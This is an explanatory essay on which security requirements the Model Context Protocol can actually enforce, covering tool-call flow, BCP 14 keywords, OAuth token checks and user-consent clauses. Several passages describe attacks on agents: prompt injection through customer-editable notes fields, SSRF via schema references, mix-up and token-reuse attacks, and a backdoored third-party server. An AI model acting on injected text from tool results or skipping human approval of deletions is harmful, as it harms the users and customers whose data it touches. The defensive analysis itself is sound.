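# Which Security Requirements Can Agent Tool Protocols Enforce?

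## What are tool protocols, and when does a specification bind?

A tool protocol is a shared set of rules for the messages between a language-model application and the outside programs it uses. A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order, send an email or change a file, it needs surrounding software that finds the request in that text, passes it to another program and returns the result. People usually call a model an agent when it works this way and chooses its own next steps. The functions it can call are its tools.

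Before shared protocols, developers wrote separate code to connect each application to each tool. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) describes vendor-specific code, non-standard authentication and a different data format for each provider, with changes needed whenever somebody swapped the model or the tool. Connecting ten applications to fifty tools could take five hundred connectors. If all sixty follow one protocol, developers implement it once for each application or tool.

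The most widely used protocol of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. OpenAI began supporting it in March 2025. That December, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI, Google and other companies. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites counts of over 170,000 tools and over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. MCP's maintainers name each revision of the specification by its date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. In its release post, they report close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP software (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

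### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company's support staff use an AI assistant connected to the customer database. The assistant is the host, the application that a person uses, which runs the model and controls whether a tool call goes ahead. The host contains a client, which maintains the connection to one server. The server is the program that offers tools to the client and carries out the calls. Here, its tools are `search_records`, which finds customers in the database, and `delete_record`, which permanently removes one.

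A staff member asks the assistant to clear up a duplicate entry. The model has used `search_records`, found two entries for the same customer, and is about to delete one.

The groundwork came earlier, when the client sent the server a request named `tools/list` and the server answered with a definition of each tool. As the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page sets out, a definition contains a name, a description, a schema for the inputs and, optionally, annotations, which are structured hints about how the tool behaves. The definition of the deletion tool might look like this:

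```json
{
  "name": "delete_record",
  "description": "Permanently delete one customer record",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "record_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["record_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The host places this definition in the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context also includes the user's request and the definitions from any other servers the host has connected. It doesn't include the code behind `delete_record`, so the model names the tool and fills in a record number based on the description.

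Nothing has happened to the database yet. The host now has to decide what to do with the model's choice: run it at once, show it to the user and wait for an answer, or refuse it. MCP does not prescribe any particular way of involving the user at this point. If the host goes ahead, the client sends the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_record",
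    "arguments": { "record_id": "C-2291" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server deletes the record and returns a short text confirming the deletion. The host adds that text to the context, and the model either reports to the user or makes another call.

| Step | Who controls it | What the server can see | What the host can see |
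|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Server | The request for the list | The definitions, but not the code behind them |
| Reading the definition | Host | Nothing | The whole context |
| Choosing a tool | Model | Nothing | The tool and the arguments |
| Deciding whether to run it | Host, with or without the user | Nothing, unless a call arrives | Everything |
| Execution | Server | Everything | Nothing until the result arrives |
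| Returning the result | Server writes it, host passes it to the model | Its own text, but not what the model makes of it | The text, but not whether it is true |

Much of this limited visibility is deliberate. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes a design principle that the full conversation stays with the host, and that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers. This protects the user by, for example, keeping the operator of the customer-records server from learning that the same conversation also touched on somebody's salary. But it also hides information that the host and server would need to check on each other. No field in the call above shows whether a person approved the deletion. The host, in turn, receives a line of text confirming that the record is gone, but cannot tell whether the server first sent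 a copy somewhere else.

The steps where the model reads something carry a further risk. Tool definitions and results reach it as ordinary language, in the same context as the user's instructions, and Krakauer and Schaad point out that a model cannot reliably distinguish material to process from instructions to follow. In a prompt injection, the model takes text from an outside source as an instruction. This can happen even when the server is not malicious. For example, if customers can edit a notes field in their own records, `search_records` will pass whatever they typed there to the model.

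Syed (2026) notes in *MCP Security Considerations*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, that the model's reasoning produces a call's parameters, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the call. Syed therefore wants servers to treat every parameter as untrusted. In this example, that includes the record number, even when the request is well-formed and comes from a reputable host.

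### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY mean

MCP's maintainers write the protocol's rules using terms from Best Current Practice 14 (BCP 14), a pair of short documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. One of them, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997), defines the terms. MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification, and MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition. SHOULD lets an implementer do otherwise for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

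Bradner's text left it unclear whether a lower-case "must" meant the same as "MUST". Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), published as RFC 8174, clarified that the key words have their defined meanings only in capitals and their normal English meanings in lower case. MCP's specification adopts this rule in its opening paragraphs.

The rule matters for MCP because the principles on user consent on the specification's front page use a lower-case "must". These principles may still be normative (that is, they may lay down requirements), since Leiba also notes that a good deal of normative text does not use the keywords. But a lower-case "must" has no defined strength, so two developers can read the same sentence and disagree about how much freedom it allows, and nothing in BCP 14 settles the disagreement.

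### Who notices a breach?

A specification cannot enforce its own requirements, even those marked with a capitalised MUST. Bucknall and colleagues note that, for both internet and agent protocols, a central group approves the specification, but third parties implement it and can deviate from it. In their account, such protocols succeed through soft power and network effects, meaning that a protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

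Network effects pressure developers to fix only the breaches of a specification that interrupt communication. If a client sends garbled requests, servers reject them, and the developer will fix the client. But a client that deletes customer records without asking anyone can still communicate normally with servers, so network effects give its developer no reason to change it.

A clause therefore binds when another party can notice a breach and respond to it by refusing a message, excluding the offender or imposing some other penalty. This does not depend on the strength of the keyword, so a SHOULD can be easier to enforce than a MUST. Under the current revision, servers SHOULD return their tools in a consistent order, and any client can check this by requesting the list twice. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but no server can observe how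 a client treats them.

MCP's requirements fall into three grades, according to where evidence of a violation appears. Some violations are visible in the messages, some can be found by testing or inspection, and some are visible only inside one party's deployment.

Some breaches are visible in the messages, such as omitting a required field under `_meta` in the call above. MCP has been stateless since the July revision, so each request has to contain everything the server needs to process it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* page therefore requires the protocol version and the client's capabilities on every request, and a server MUST reject a request that lacks either, with error code -32602. If the version line were deleted from the example, a compliant server would return an error and leave record C-2291 where it was. The client's developer would learn of the mistake on the first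 attempt, without needing an inspector. Several of MCP's authorization rules work the same way, including the one that requires a server to refuse an access token issued for a different server.

A breach that is visible in the messages can still go undetected if the receiver does not check for it. For example, a lenient server that guesses a missing version lets the breach pass. A well-formed message can also contain false information. Clients and servers SHOULD identify themselves by name and version, but the protocol does not verify what they send, and the specification advises against relying on those names for security decisions.

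Other breaches don't show up in ordinary traffic and are found only by deliberate testing. A tool's input schema can use `$ref` to refer to a definition stored elsewhere, possibly at a web address. If a client fetched such addresses automatically, a schema's author could make the client's machine send requests to any address, perhaps one inside the company's private network. Implementations therefore MUST NOT fetch them automatically. The owner of the customer-records server would not ordinarily know whether a given client obeys, but a tester can find out by publishing a schema that points to an address the tester controls and watching for a request.

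Somebody then has to act on the test results. MCP's maintainers do some of this by ranking SDKs in tiers, based partly on their pass rate in conformance tests, which are automated checks that software exchanges messages as the specification requires. Their blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports that the official Ruby SDK reached the top tier with a 100% pass rate. That rating doesn't show that every application built with the SDK conforms. A test result also applies only to the version tested, and later versions may behave differently. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions before its developer added a backdoor that copied users' emails to an outside machine.

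The remaining requirements are those whose breach is visible only inside one party's deployment, and the decision to delete a record is the obvious case. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and SHOULD log tool use for audit. But the customer-records server receives the same `tools/call` message whether the member of staff read the request carefully, clicked "allow" out of habit or never saw it. A new field that declared "the user approved this" would not help much by itself, because the host would fill it in and the server would still have to rely on the host's claim. Whoever runs the host can check for a breach, as can an auditor with access to the logs (if the host kept any), but neither is a party to the protocol.

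The boundary between testing and deployment is not perfectly sharp. Anyone can install a publicly available host and check whether it asks for confirmation before deleting something, but an outsider cannot see whether a particular company has since turned that confirmation off. Compliance with the same clause can therefore be testable in the product as shipped but hidden in the product as used, which is the one that matters to a customer whose record is deleted.

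### What MCP's maintainers concede

The front page of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, in the previous revision (2025-11-25), lists four groups of principles: user consent and control, data privacy, tool safety, and controls on sampling, which lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. The maintainers then write that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and list five things that implementers SHOULD do, the first of which is to build robust consent and authorization flows into their applications.

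The current revision very probably keeps the sentence. The maintainers had already rewritten the draft front page on the official Model Context Protocol site for the stateless design, and it still contains the sentence word for word. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes since November, covers changes from session handling to error codes but none to the security principles. Bucknall and colleagues, who consulted the July front page in September 2026, quote its consent principles in the same words as before. The only visible difference in the draft is the removal of the group on sampling, which fits with the July revision deprecating that feature.

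The concession covers only "these" principles, most of which concern what a host shows its user, what the user agrees to, and where data goes afterwards. All of this happens inside an individual deployment. One principle asks that users "understand" all data access and operations, but the evidence of that understanding is in the user's mind. The concession does not cover the rules about message fields or access tokens, which one party to the protocol can and does enforce by refusing the other.

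Outside readers have been more critical. Bucknall and colleagues take the consent principles as an example of MCP placing responsibility for safety and privacy on downstream developers and end users. The US National Security Agency, in a report that predates the July revision, judged that the specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections". How fair that criticism is depends on the protection. If the missing protection is a check that one party could run on the other's messages, the maintainers can add it in a later revision, and it is fair to blame them until they do. But the server could not check whether the host followed a rule about what to show a member of staff before deleting record C-2291, however the maintainers worded it.

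## Which security requirements can the protocol enforce?

In MCP, most of the security rules that one party can enforce against another govern whether a client may use a server and for what purposes. A server can judge this from the request, which includes an access token, a string that represents the client's permission. The server checks this token before doing anything else.

MCP borrows this scheme from OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your account. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves the request. The authorization server then issues a token to the application, which never receives the user's password. In the running example, suppose the company's authorization server is at `login.example.com` and the customer-records server is at `records.example.com`. The staff member logs in at `login.example.com`, and the assistant's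 client sends the resulting token to the records server with every call.

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *RFC 8707* therefore lists restricting each token to one specific resource as a condition for safe use. Much of the flow below serves to meet that condition.

### When do the authorization rules apply?

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization OPTIONAL. Implementations that support it over HTTP SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. Those that use the STDIO transport, where the host runs the server as a local process and communicates with it through standard input and output, SHOULD NOT follow these rules; they take credentials from the environment instead. The November 2025 revision used the same wording. Clients and servers MAY also agree on their own authorization scheme.

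Nearly every MUST in the authorization flow is conditional. A developer who puts the records server on the open internet without a login breaks none of the authorization rules, and clients will still connect to it. Model Context Protocol separately requires servers to "implement proper access controls" for their tools, but it doesn't define "proper" or specify how a client should respond to a server that requires no token.

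The STDIO exemption is better justified because the client starts the local process itself, so there is no unknown party for a token to keep out. But a local records server still needs a database password, and the protocol messages don't show the client what that password permits. The checks on tokens, audiences and issuers described below don't take place over STDIO.

### Finding the authorization server

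The client first sends its request without a token. Agentic AI Foundation's walk-through treats this as correct behaviour because the agent isn't expected to know where to get one. The records server responds with HTTP status 401 and can include the address of a metadata document, which the client fetches to learn which authorization server to use. If the response lacks that address, the client tries two standard locations. If a server publishes no such document, only clients configured by hand can use it, so its developer will soon learn of the problem.

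Next the client downloads the authorization server's own metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the `issuer` value in that document to be identical to the identifier the client used to find it. If a document from `attacker.example` lists `honest.example` as its issuer, the client MUST NOT use it.

In both steps the client fetches addresses that somebody else chose. A malicious server can exploit this by listing an address inside the company's private network, much as a hostile schema could with `$ref`. The rule here is looser than the issuer comparison, which leaves no room for argument. Under Model Context Protocol's security guidance, clients running on servers MUST consider the risk and "implement appropriate mitigations", but they can choose which ones, and blocking private addresses is only a SHOULD. Even if a tester showed that a client had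 fetched an internal address, the developer could argue that the mitigations suited the network.

### Sending the user to log in

The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, which sends it back with a short-lived authorization code that the client exchanges for a token. An attacker may be able to intercept the code in the browser. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a stolen code useless on its own. The client generates a secret and includes only a hash of it in the login request. Nobody can practically recover the secret from the hash. When the client redeems the code, it sends the secret itself, and the authorization server checks that it matches the hash.

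Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to check the authorization server's metadata for the field `code_challenge_methods_supported` and to refuse to proceed if it is absent. A client can therefore detect a violation before the user enters a password. OpenID Connect, a widely used login layer on top of OAuth, doesn't define this field in its own metadata standard. Operators of OpenID Connect servers, who may never have read the MCP specification, must therefore add the field, or compliant MCP clients will refuse to proceed.

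However, the client only checks that the authorization server lists the field. A server that listed it but accepted any secret would look normal to an honest client, which always sends the right one. Someone would have to redeem a code with a wrong secret to detect the problem.

The authorization server also needs to identify the application, or client, making the request. Client ID Metadata Documents are now MCP's preferred method when the client and authorization server have no prior relationship. The client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes the application's name and the addresses the browser may return to. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorization server MUST check that the identifier in the document exactly matches the document's address, and that the return address in the login request is one of those listed. If either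 check fails, the application gets an error instead of an authorization code.

This works less well for desktop applications, whose return address is on the user's machine. The document proves control of a domain but not which local program is listening for the code, so a hostile program can present a well-known application's identifier. The user will then see the well-known name on the approval screen. The authorization server MUST clearly display the hostname of the return address, but this helps only if the user understands what the hostname means.

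Other registration methods give the client credentials that belong to one authorization server. The client MUST store these under that server's issuer identifier, MUST NOT use them with any other authorization server, and MUST register again when the records server moves to a new one. If the client breaks this rule and sends its old credentials to the new authorization server, an honest operator's software won't recognise them and will refuse. A malicious operator can keep them, and nobody else sees the message. In this case, which matters most, compliance depends on how the client's developer wrote the code.

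Finally, the login request names the server that the token is for, using a parameter called `resource`:

```text
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Frecords.example.com
```

The client MUST send the `resource` parameter in the authorization request and again when it redeems the code, whether or not the authorization server supports it. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required this in its June 2025 revision. The authorization server can detect when a client omits the parameter, but under RFC 8707 it MAY either reject the request with an `invalid_target` error or proceed with a default.

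### Which authorization server answered?

*RFC 9207* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett) points out that in basic OAuth, when the browser returns with a code, nothing in the response identifies the authorization server that issued it. This doesn't matter to an application that uses only one authorization server. But an MCP client may deal with a different one for each MCP server the user connects, and an attacker may control one of these authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into sending them a code or token that an honest authorization server issued. PKCE alone doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the PKCE secret to the attacker along with the code.

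The remedy is a parameter called `iss`, in which the authorization server identifies itself. Before sending the user away, the client records the issuer it expects. When the response arrives, it compares the two strings exactly, so that even a trailing slash counts as a difference. If they differ, the client must reject the response before sending the code anywhere. What it does when `iss` is missing depends on whether the authorization server's metadata advertises support for it:

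| Support advertised? | `iss` in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare, and reject on a mismatch |
| Yes | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | Compare, and reject on a mismatch |
| No | No | Proceed |

The last row leaves a gap in the protection because authorization servers SHOULD send `iss` but are not required to, so the flow can legitimately continue without it. The maintainers acknowledge that the check gives no protection when an honest authorization server omits the parameter. Lauber (2026) explains in *SEP-2468*, the proposal that added the check to MCP, that this compromise exists because not every authorization server sends `iss` yet. Rejecting every response without it would lock out users whose login systems have done nothing malicious. The maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a future revision.

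Lauber also considered giving the client a separate redirect URI for each issuer, so that the client could tell who sent a response by where it arrived. But a Client ID Metadata Document is static and can't list a URI for every issuer the client might later use. The protocol's preferred registration method therefore rules out the main alternative to `iss`, which makes it harder to justify leaving the gap in the last row open for long.

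Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett argue that an attacker who can alter `iss` on its way through the browser can already read the code in the same response, and so doesn't need a mix-up attack to steal it. A more likely failure is that the client never checks `iss`. Its users can still log in normally at every honest authorization server, so the omission stays hidden until a tester returns a wrong `iss` or an attacker exploits it.

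### A token for the wrong server

The client now redeems the code and receives its access token, which it must attach to every HTTP request. Suppose the company also runs a calendar server that uses the same authorization server. Somebody who has found a staff member's token in the calendar server's logs sends it to the records server, with a well-formed request to delete record C-2291. Decoded, the token might contain:

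```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "staff-0417",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com"
}
```

The signature is genuine, the staff member exists and the token hasn't expired. But `aud`, the audience, names the calendar server. The records server MUST check that an incoming token was issued for its own use, and it answers this one with a refusal:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
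WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://records.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

Audience binding restricts each token to the server it was issued for. This is important for agents because one host may hold tokens for many servers run by unrelated operators. Without audience binding, any of those operators could reuse a token at other servers that trust the same authorization server.

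A token can also name the right server but lack a permission, which OAuth calls a scope, that the call requires. If the staff member's token has only a scope for reading records, the records server can refuse a call to `delete_record` with HTTP status 403 and name the missing scope, so the client can ask the user to approve it. The server may also leave `delete_record` out of the tool list it returns for that token. Scopes let the server check whether the client has permission to delete records, but not whether a person approved a particular deletion.

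How much that helps depends on how narrow the permissions are. Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need, but if the server's 401 response doesn't specify any, the prescribed fallback is to request every scope in the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the minimum for basic functions, but a server's developer can include a scope that allows deletion, and many users will approve whatever scopes they are shown.

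The server's checks constrain whoever sends the token but reveal little about the server itself. An honest client never sends a token for the wrong audience, so its normal traffic doesn't show whether the server would accept one. A tester can find out by deliberately sending one such token.

### Where token binding stops

Audience binding also depends on the authorization server, which has to write the audience into the token. RFC 8707 makes this only a SHOULD. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) states that authorization servers in deployed systems may honour the `resource` parameter, ignore it, accept only some of the requested values or substitute others. The client can't reliably tell which of these happened, because OAuth treats tokens as opaque to clients and an audience value need not resemble the resource server's address.

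If the token has no audience, a strict records server will refuse it unless the server has another way to verify that the token was meant for it. Refusing the token is safe, but nobody can use the server until the company changes its login system, and a developer under pressure may relax the check instead.

McGuinness and Hanson describe an attack that exploits the uncertainty. A malicious server publishes metadata naming an honest authorization server that ignores `resource`. The user recognises the login page and approves. The client then delivers the token to the malicious server, whose operator can reuse it at another service that accepts tokens from the same authorization server. The `iss` check wouldn't catch this, because the response did come from the authorization server the client expected. McGuinness and Hanson propose that the authorization server state in its response which resource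 the token is valid for, so that the client can compare it with the resource it requested. Their proposal was an Internet-Draft in March 2026, which is a working document and not a standard.

The records server's use of a valid token is even harder to check. If the server needs invoices from a separate billing service, it MUST NOT forward the staff member's token there, a practice known as token passthrough. It has to use a separate token from the billing service's authorization server. Passthrough can make the billing service's logs identify the wrong party and can bypass controls such as rate limits. If the records server also fails to check the tokens it receives, someone with a stolen token can use the server to reach the billing service's data.

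The client can't detect whether the records server forwarded its token to the billing service, because it sends one token and receives one result either way. The billing service can detect this and refuse the token, because the token's audience is the records server. Passthrough therefore works only where the upstream service doesn't check audiences, or where the token is broad enough to cover both services. The MCP specification can't require the billing service to check the audience, because the billing service isn't a party to the protocol.

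Passthrough can contribute to a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority ends up using that authority for someone who lacks it. For instance, the billing service may trust a forwarded token on the assumption that the records server has already validated it.

The specification separately addresses an attack involving proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to an outside service. A proxy may use a single fixed identifier at that service for all the applications behind it. Once a user has approved the identifier, the outside authorization server may skip its approval screen the next time. An attacker who has registered an application with the proxy can then gain access in the user's name if the user follows a malicious link. The proxy MUST therefore obtain the user's separate consent for each application before sending them to the outside service.

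The outside authorization server can't detect whether the proxy asked for consent for each application, because it receives the same identifier whichever application began the request. A tester can check by registering two applications with the proxy, approving one, and seeing whether the other gets its own consent screen. The staff member could easily overlook a missing screen, since login systems often skip such screens for good reasons.

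### Checks on the messages themselves

Some of MCP's most enforceable rules don't involve tokens. Over HTTP, a client must now copy a few fields from the body of each request into its headers, so that a gateway on the network can route or filter calls without reading the body. This creates an opportunity for deception. Consider the following request, shortened here:

```http
POST /records HTTP/1.1
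Mcp-Name: search_records
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "delete_record",
              "arguments": { "record_id": "C-2291" } } }
```

Suppose a request's header names a search but its body names a deletion. A gateway that reads only the header, permitting searches and blocking deletions, would let the request through, and a server that acted on the body without checking the header would then delete the record. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020, `HeaderMismatch`. The server must reject a request with a missing header in the same way. It has both the header and the body when it decides, so it doesn't need outside information or have to trust anyone.

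The gateway has no such assurance about requests that use older protocol versions, because earlier revisions didn't require the comparison. A gateway that enforces policy from these headers SHOULD therefore reject a request that declares an older version or no version.

Clients also enforce a related rule on servers. A server can mark one of a tool's parameters with `x-mcp-header`, which makes the client copy that parameter's value into a header too. The records server might mark a `region` parameter so that a gateway can send each call to the right data centre. The header name must be non-empty and unique within the tool, and it can't contain control characters such as line breaks, which could corrupt the request. The parameter must be a string, an integer or a boolean. If any marking breaks these constraints, a client using HTTP MUST drop that tool from the list and SHOULD log a warning,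 while leaving the server's other tools available. No compliant HTTP client will then offer the tool to a model, which gives the server's developer a strong reason to fix it.

Server developers SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal data for copying into headers, where network intermediaries can read them. A client can check the form of a header name, such as its length, but it can't be sure from a schema that a parameter called `reference` won't hold a passport number.

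The requirements for tool results are weaker. A server can publish an output schema that describes the structure of a tool's result. If it does, its structured results MUST conform to the schema, but clients only SHOULD validate them. Suppose the schema for `search_records` requires a `record_id` for each customer, but the server returns a list of customers without them. A client that validates the result will detect the error, but one that doesn't may pass the result to the model, which might guess the missing identifiers. Both clients may comply with the specification, because it allows clients to enforce the server's obligation but doesn't strictly require them to.

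Making client validation a MUST would be easy and would catch more malformed results. But a result that fits the schema could still contain a record number for the wrong customer or a prompt injection in a notes field.

### What did the July 2026 revision tighten?

Several of these checks are recent. The change list for revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol includes the `iss` comparison, the required request headers and the `x-mcp-header` feature. It also includes the rule that ties client credentials to their issuer, but as a clarification. With Dynamic Client Registration, a client registers itself automatically with each authorization server. The maintainers deprecated this method in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents, but it remains available for authorization servers that don't support them.

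Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists six refinements to authorization and argues that none is a fundamentally new concept. OAuth deployments had used the same ideas for years. Two of the six are issuer checks and credential binding. Three give clearer guidance on discovery, on refresh tokens (which let a client obtain new access tokens without another login) and on keeping earlier permissions when a client asks for more. The sixth requires clients that use Dynamic Client Registration to declare whether they are web or native applications.

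That last change is modest but largely self-enforcing. Under OpenID Connect, a client that omits the declaration counts as a web application, and the authorization server may then reject a return address on the user's own machine. The developer of a desktop application discovers the omission when login fails. A client that ignores the new `iss` rule, however, can keep working for years. The header comparison is probably the most firmly enforced of the July additions, because the server can detect a violation in any request.

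The revision also removed MCP's sessions, which used an identifier to link successive requests, and so changed where one security check belongs. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished batch of deletions, now returns an explicit handle that the client sends back as an ordinary argument. The model can see the handle, and an attacker might obtain or guess it. Servers therefore MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and they SHOULD tie each handle to the user whose token came with the original request. A tester can check this by presenting one user's handle with another user's token.

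The new requirements don't apply to software that supports only an older revision. Developers who upgrade also need to check the error codes, because the maintainers changed `HeaderMismatch` from -32001 to -32020 while drafting the revision. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that the C# SDK's documentation still showed the old number, so a client written from it might not recognise the reason for a correct refusal.

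## Which requirements can it only recommend?

The records server can refuse a bad token or a mismatched header, but it can't check whether a member of staff agreed to delete record C-2291. The assistant also can't check how carefully the server handles what it receives. MCP has rules about both, many of them on the *Tools* page, which also contains the `x-mcp-header` rule. The table sorts the main ones by keyword.

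| Keyword | Requirement | Falls on | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUST | Validate all tool inputs | Server | That a particular bad input got through |
| MUST | Implement proper access controls | Server | That one test account can reach another's data |
| MUST | Rate limit tool calls | Server | That a limit exists, if the tester hits it |
| MUST | Sanitize tool outputs | Server | What text came back, but not whether it should have |
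| SHOULD | Keep a human able to deny tool calls | Host | Whether the product as shipped allows it |
| SHOULD | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Whether the product as shipped asks, for operations the tester thinks sensitive |
| SHOULD | Show tool inputs to the user before the call | Client | Whether the product as shipped shows them |
| SHOULD | Log tool use for audit | Client | Nothing, without access to the deployment |
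| must | Obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool | Host | Whether the product as shipped asks, but not what the user understood |
| must | Obtain consent before exposing user data to servers | Host | The same |

A requirement's keyword, MUST or SHOULD, is a poor guide to whether compliance can be tested. Clients SHOULD set timeouts for tool calls, and a tester can check this by running a server that never answers. Servers MUST sanitize their outputs, but no comparable test exists for that requirement.

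### Server duties that nobody else can confirm

The four server duties rank as high as any requirement in the specification, but Model Context Protocol lists each in a few words and doesn't define what would satisfy it. If a tester calls `search_records` a thousand times in a minute and the server answers every call, the server may have no rate limit, or it may have a limit of two thousand. The specification sets no number, so the tester can't tell whether the server violates the requirement or just has a high limit.

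Sanitizing is harder still, because text can be dangerous in different ways to a database, a web page and a model. A server can remove characters that a browser would run as code. But a notes field containing "please close the old account" could be a customer's genuine request or a prompt injection, depending on who wrote it and why. If a server removed every sentence that looked like an instruction, it would delete notes that support staff need.

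Input validation is easier to test when it is defined specifically. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) defines it for tools that fetch web addresses. An attacker who influences the model can get such a tool to request an address inside the company's network. Syed would require the server to check the IP address when it connects, because a hostname can point to a public address during an earlier check and to a private one a moment later.

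Syed's open-source scanner, mcp-safeguard, tests for this flaw with three requests. The first goes to an ordinary outside address, the second to an address that redirects to a restricted one, and the third directly to a restricted address. If the restricted address is reachable, the scanner marks the server as affected. Syed has run it only against purpose-built test servers and leaves production servers to future work. Even so, the design suggests that "validate all tool inputs" is uncheckable as much because the wording is vague as because the code is hidden. Tests of a more specific rule could prove a breach but not compliance, since they cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

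### How much consent does MCP ask for?

The Model Context Protocol specification covers user consent in several places, with varying strength and scope. According to the front page, hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, with "must" in lower case. The *Tools* page recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations" and confirmation prompts "for operations", but later narrows the prompts to "sensitive operations".

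Three developers could each follow one of these sentences in good faith and build different products. When the assistant searches for a duplicate customer and then deletes it, both calls need consent under the front page. Under the narrowest clause, only the deletion needs a prompt, and only if removing a duplicate counts as sensitive. A stop button that the user could press in time might be enough to provide the ability to deny.

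One way to reconcile them is to allow consent in advance. A staff member who once clicked "always allow" for `delete_record` has arguably consented to every later deletion, because the front page doesn't say that consent must be fresh for each call. But this stretches the sentence a long way, because a single click on the day the company installed the assistant would then cover deleting, months later, a record that didn't exist when they clicked.

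BCP 14 doesn't resolve this, because it defines its keywords only when they are capitalised, and the front page's "must" is in lower case. An ordinary reader would take the consent sentence as an obligation, arguably a stricter one than the SHOULDs on the *Tools* page, but a developer who compiles a checklist by searching for capitalised keywords will miss it. If a customer complains that nobody approved a deletion, the customer can cite the front page and the developer can cite the *Tools* page, and the specification has no rule for deciding which prevails.

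The recommendations on showing inputs and keeping logs are clearer about their purpose. Clients should show a tool's inputs so that the user can catch data leaks, whether accidental or caused by an attacker. For example, if injected text led the model to paste one customer's details into a query to an unrelated server, a user who saw the query could stop it. A log lets an auditor reconstruct what happened, but it can't stop anything. The maintainers don't specify what a log entry should contain or how long the host should keep it, so a host that records only a tool's name and the time of the call could claim to comply.

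### Why leave these open?

Agents often work with nobody watching. Suppose the company runs the assistant every night to merge duplicate customer records. If MCP required a person to approve each deletion, the company would have to get someone up to do it, drop the job or break the specification. Many companies would probably break it, and a MUST that developers routinely ignore makes the other MUSTs seem optional. BCP 14 intends SHOULD for cases much like this one, where the company has a valid reason to depart from the recommendation. The company can weigh the risk and, for example, let the nightly job archive records but never delete them.

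Interfaces also vary. A dialog box suits a desktop application but not a voice assistant, and a program running inside another company's service may have no screen. A clause precise enough to test would have to describe a particular kind of approval, which would exclude some of these products, so any clause that covered them all would be about as vague as the present wording.

Model Context Protocol also doesn't define "sensitive", and the word has no agreed meaning. Whether a call is sensitive depends on its arguments and the data as well as the tool. A search may expose a customer's medical debt, while a deletion may only remove an empty duplicate. The server's operator knows what the records contain and the host has the user's request, but neither necessarily has both pieces of information. A fixed list of sensitive operations would miss dangerous calls and interrupt people over harmless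 ones, and people who see too many prompts may stop reading them.

Finally, a stronger keyword wouldn't let the server see what happens in the host. It could even do harm, because the operator of the records server might believe that every compliant host had asked a person first and therefore remove the 30-day recovery period for deleted records. With a SHOULD, the operator at least has a warning not to rely on that.

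BCP 14 advises authors to use its strongest keywords sparingly, where software needs them to work together or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. Client and server can communicate without confirmation prompts, but the prompts arguably meet the second condition because they can prevent harm such as an unwanted deletion. The maintainers could therefore have used MUST here and still followed BCP 14's advice.

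### Do optional safeguards become absent ones?

Critics of this approach point to developers' incentives when a requirement is optional. A confirmation screen takes time to build and slows users down, and it often benefits someone who had no say in choosing the product, such as a customer whose record would otherwise be lost. Under BCP 14, a developer who ignores a SHOULD is supposed to understand and weigh the consequences first, but doesn't have to record that reasoning, so outsiders can't tell a careful exception from an oversight.

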